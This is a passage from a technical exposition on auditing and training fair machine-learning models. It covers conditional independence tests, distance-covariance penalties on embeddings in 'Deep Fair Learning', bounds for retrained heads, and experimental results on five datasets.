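The problem disappears when the outcome is yes/no, because the auditor can run an ordinary independence test within each outcome group. With a numeric outcome, the auditor has to assume something about how predictions and attributes vary with Y. Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumption is easy to judge. It predicts Ŷ from Y and S from Y with any two regression methods, then checks whether the residuals are correlated. It is valid if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, which happens, for example, if each error shrinks faster than 1/√n.

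Testing whether the residuals are fully independent can reject a fair model, even though it seems like a stricter check. Shah and Peters give an example. Suppose Y, U and V are independent random variables with mean zero, the prediction is YU, and the attribute is YV. The prediction and the attribute are independent given Y, so the model is fair. But both residuals tend to be large when Y is far from zero and small when it is near zero. They are therefore dependent, and a good test of their independence would reject the model.

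Kernel tests of conditional independence replace the two regressions with estimates of the average features of Ŷ and S at each value of Y. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* proves that the difficulty of testing comes entirely from these estimates. If the auditor knew the true averages, a valid test that eventually detects every violation would exist. With estimated averages, the errors in the two estimates can follow similar patterns in Y, which the test wrongly counts as unfairness. Testing more people with the same imperfect estimates makes this worse, because the threshold for rejection falls as more people are tested while the spurious dependence stays the same.

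In one simulation, the test wrongly reported dependence in 21% of runs when the regressions and the dependence under study involved the same coordinate of the conditioning variable, and in 10% when they involved different coordinates. Choosing the kernel on that variable to make the test as sensitive as possible can increase false alarms. With 200 observations to fit the regressions, false alarms rose sharply at some kernel widths, and the selection method tended to select those widths. With 1,000 observations, the false alarm rate stayed under control at every width. An auditor who tests more people therefore needs more accurate regressions.

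Sometimes the conditioning variable is a text or an image, as when an employer wants to treat applicants with equally good CVs equally. The usual approach is to replace the CV with an embedding from a neural network. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) shows that this adds another bias. If the embedding leaves out a detail that is related to both the prediction and the attribute, the two can be dependent given the embedding even though they are independent given the full CV. The paper proposes a test that tolerates a stated amount of missing information, but an auditor generally cannot determine the right amount from the data. It describes its results as "largely negative", since without outside knowledge an auditor can hardly tell a real violation from a fault of the embedding.

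### Penalising the embedding in Deep Fair Learning

A guarantee about a model's predictions no longer holds once someone replaces the network's final part, called the head. Companies often keep the embedding and train a new head on it. If the original penalty applied only to the predictions, the embedding may still contain plenty of information about S, which the new head can use.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, therefore penalise the embedding. Their encoder turns the inputs into an embedding R, a head predicts the outcome from R, and training adjusts both to minimise

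$$E[\text{loss}]+\eta\,\mathrm{DC}(R,S)-\mu\,\mathrm{DC}(R,Y),$$

where DC is the squared distance covariance. A second version, for equalised odds, replaces the middle term with an average of distance covariances among people with the same outcome. As with *FairSplit*, exact independence of R from S would carry over to every head.

The last term rewards embeddings that are informative about the outcome, and it can also keep the encoder from lowering the penalty just by shrinking R. Distance covariance is proportional to the scale of R, so without the last term, the encoder could divide every coordinate by 100 and the head could multiply it by 100 again, which would cut the penalty to a hundredth without changing any prediction. With the term, shrinking R raises the objective whenever μDC(R, Y) is larger than ηDC(R, S). In practice, training does not seem to have shrunk R this way even without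 the term. When Shi and colleagues dropped it in a test on predicting occupations, accuracy and both fairness measures barely changed.

### The excess risk and the embedding's dependence

The 2026 revision of the paper proves a chain of results. The first concerns the excess risk Δₙ, which is how much worse the trained encoder and head are than the best possible pair, measured by the population value of the objective above. Let β_g and β_f describe the smoothness of the best encoder and head, roughly as the number of derivatives they have, and let d be the number of inputs, which is also the length of the embedding. Up to logarithmic factors, the average excess risk is at most a constant times

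$$n^{-\beta_f/(2\beta_f+d)}+n^{-s\beta_g/(2\beta_g+d)},\qquad s=\min(\beta_f,1).$$

The bound shrinks very slowly when d is large. The smallest data set in the paper's experiments has 62 inputs. If the best encoder and head both have smoothness 2, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/33), so halving it would take 2³³ (more than eight billion) times as many people. The actual error may fall much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it. By contrast, the error in estimating HSIC for a finished model shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions.

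The second result turns excess risk into a limit on the dependence that remains in the learned embedding R̂. Write R₀ for the best embedding and δ for the root mean square distance between the two, after rotating, reflecting and shifting one to match the other as closely as possible. If S is a single yes/no attribute, then

$$\mathrm{DC}(\hat R,S)\le \mathrm{DC}(R_0,S)+\frac{2\Delta_n}{\eta}+\frac{16(\eta+2\mu)}{\eta}\,\delta .$$

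The first term is the unfairness of the best trade-off, and more data does not reduce it. If training minimises the objective, the other two terms shrink as the sample grows. With η = μ = 1, the last term is 48δ, so the bound is informative only if δ is tiny. The result also assumes that the best embedding is unique apart from rotations, reflections and shifts, which is hard to check for a neural network.

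The rate applies to the encoder and head that minimise the objective on the training data, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent is not guaranteed to find this minimum. The limit on the embedding's dependence holds for any encoder and head with bounded outputs, but it is weak if their own Δₙ and δ are large. The rate is stated for the parity version of the objective, whereas the main experiments use the equalised-odds version.

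### A bound for every new head

The third result is the most useful one, because it applies to any embedding, however someone obtained it. Suppose S is 1 for a share p of people and 0 for the remaining share q. For every head h with a norm of at most M in the function space of the distance kernel,

$$\big|E[h(R)\mid S=1]-E[h(R)\mid S=0]\big|\;\le\;\frac{M}{2pq}\sqrt{\mathrm{DC}(R,S)} .$$

When S takes only the values 0 and 1, the gap between the groups is Cov(h(R), S)/(pq), so the covariance bound applies again. On these values the distance kernel on S equals the linear kernel, so the function that returns S has norm 1. The covariance is therefore at most M√HSIC, which equals M√DC/2.

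The two groups with scores of 0.499 and 0.501 show how the norm affects the bound. If the embedding is that single score, DC is 0.0005 and its square root is 0.0224. For a one-dimensional embedding, the squared norm of a head is the integral of its squared slope. A head that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the score goes from 0 to 1 has norm 1, so the bound on its gap is 0.045, while the actual gap is 0.002. A head that makes the same linear rise between scores of 0.499 and 0.501 has norm 22.4, and both its bound and its actual gap are exactly 1. A retrained head can turn a tiny remaining difference into complete separation, but only if it is very steep.

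The condition on the head is much stricter for longer embeddings, because the norm involves derivatives of order (d + 1)/2, which is 31.5 when d = 62. The slope of a standard ReLU network changes abruptly, so its norm is infinite and the theorem does not cover it directly. The same is true of yes/no decisions. For those, Shi and colleagues add to the bound twice the average error of the best approximation with norm at most M, as with the smooth stand-in for a threshold above.

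A given value of DC also allows larger gaps when one group is small. The factor 1/(2pq) is 2 for equal groups and 10.5 when one group makes up 5% of people. In the equalised-odds version, the guarantee is even weaker for rare outcomes because the penalty, like Huang and Liu's, weights each outcome by the fourth power of its share. If 10% of people have the rarer outcome, the factor for that weighting is 81 for the rarer outcome and almost exactly 1 for the common one.

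Shi and colleagues state the gap bound only for two groups. For a numeric attribute, the same argument limits covariances:

$$\big|\mathrm{Cov}\big(h(R),t(S)\big)\big|\le\tfrac12\,M\,\lVert t\rVert\sqrt{\mathrm{DC}(R,S)}$$

for any function t of the attribute with a finite norm. If ages are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and are evenly spread, taking t(S) = S shows that the best straight line through the new head's scores rises or falls by at most 6M√DC between the youngest and the oldest. This limits a trend across all ages but does not limit the gap between people aged 40 and people aged 41.

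An auditor can use these bounds without the theorems about training. An estimate of DC(R, S) on held-out people reflects whatever gradient descent actually did, and it does not assume a unique best embedding.

### Retraining in practice

To test whether fairness persists when the head is replaced, Shi and colleagues froze the trained encoder, discarded the original head and trained a new one with one hidden layer and no fairness penalty. They did this on five data sets and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. Each cell in the table gives the results for an ordinary model, the penalised model with its original head, and the penalised encoder with a new head, in that order.

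The true positive gap is the difference between groups in the rate of correct predictions for each outcome, combined over outcomes as a root mean square. The score gap measures departures from demographic parity as the largest vertical distance between the two groups' cumulative score distributions. All numbers are percentages or percentage points.

| Task and attribute | Accuracy | True positive gap | Score gap |
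|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult), gender | 77.7 → 79.2 → 79.3 | 3.6 → 3.4 → 3.5 | 12.5 → 7.3 → 7.5 |
| Bank deposit, age under 25 or not | 90.7 → 90.6 → 90.1 | 2.4 → 2.3 → 2.7 | 11.3 → 8.2 → 8.7 |
| Occupation from biography, gender | 79.8 → 77.9 → 77.8 | 15.6 → 9.0 → 9.5 | 6.7 → 6.2 → 6.8 |
| Mood of tweet, dialect | 71.2 → 74.6 → 74.2 | 39.0 → 10.5 → 10.9 | 39.9 → 8.4 → 9.1 |
| Wavy hair in photograph, gender | 83.5 → 80.1 → 79.5 | 29.1 → 3.5 → 5.5 | 48.1 → 18.0 → 19.5 |

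The new head kept most of the large improvements. It preserved 98% of the reduction in the true positive gap on the tweets, and 92% on the biographies and photographs. Small improvements were less likely to last. With the new head, the true positive gap for bank deposits and the score gap for occupations were slightly larger than with the ordinary model. The true positive gap was also larger in one of the other photograph tasks, predicting "attractive" with black hair as the sensitive attribute. It was 5.8 points for both the ordinary and penalised models, and 7.0 with a new head.

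Some of the comparisons with ordinary models overstate the method's benefit. On the Adult data, the ordinary model is a logistic regression with 77.7% accuracy, but ordinary networks in other studies reached about 85%, so the penalty probably did not improve accuracy there. The tweets come from a training set built so that most happy tweets are in African-American English and most sad ones are in Standard American English, which makes dialect unusually useful to an ordinary model for predicting sentiment.

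Shi and colleagues also compared a penalty on the embedding with one on the head's output for the occupation task, without retraining. At the same fairness weight, the embedding penalty gave 77.9% accuracy and a true positive gap of 9.0 points, while the output penalty gave 64.8% and 5.1 points. One setting of each cannot show which gives the better trade-off, especially since embeddings and outputs have different scales, so the same weight does not mean the same strength. Retraining a head on the embedding of the output-penalised network would be more informative, because the sensitive information should return there, but the retraining results do not include such a network.

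Protecting several attributes at once was harder. The gap in true positive rate between men and women for wavy hair fell from 29.1 points to 3.5 when the penalty covered gender alone, but only to 12.1 when it also covered black hair and pale skin. Shi and colleagues report gaps for each attribute separately and note that these do not measure disparities between combinations of attributes.

The new heads were also trained for the same task as the old ones, so the results do not show what happens when someone uses the embedding to predict something else. Age was the only numeric attribute in these experiments, and it was split at 25, so they did not test whether fairness across exact ages persists with new heads.
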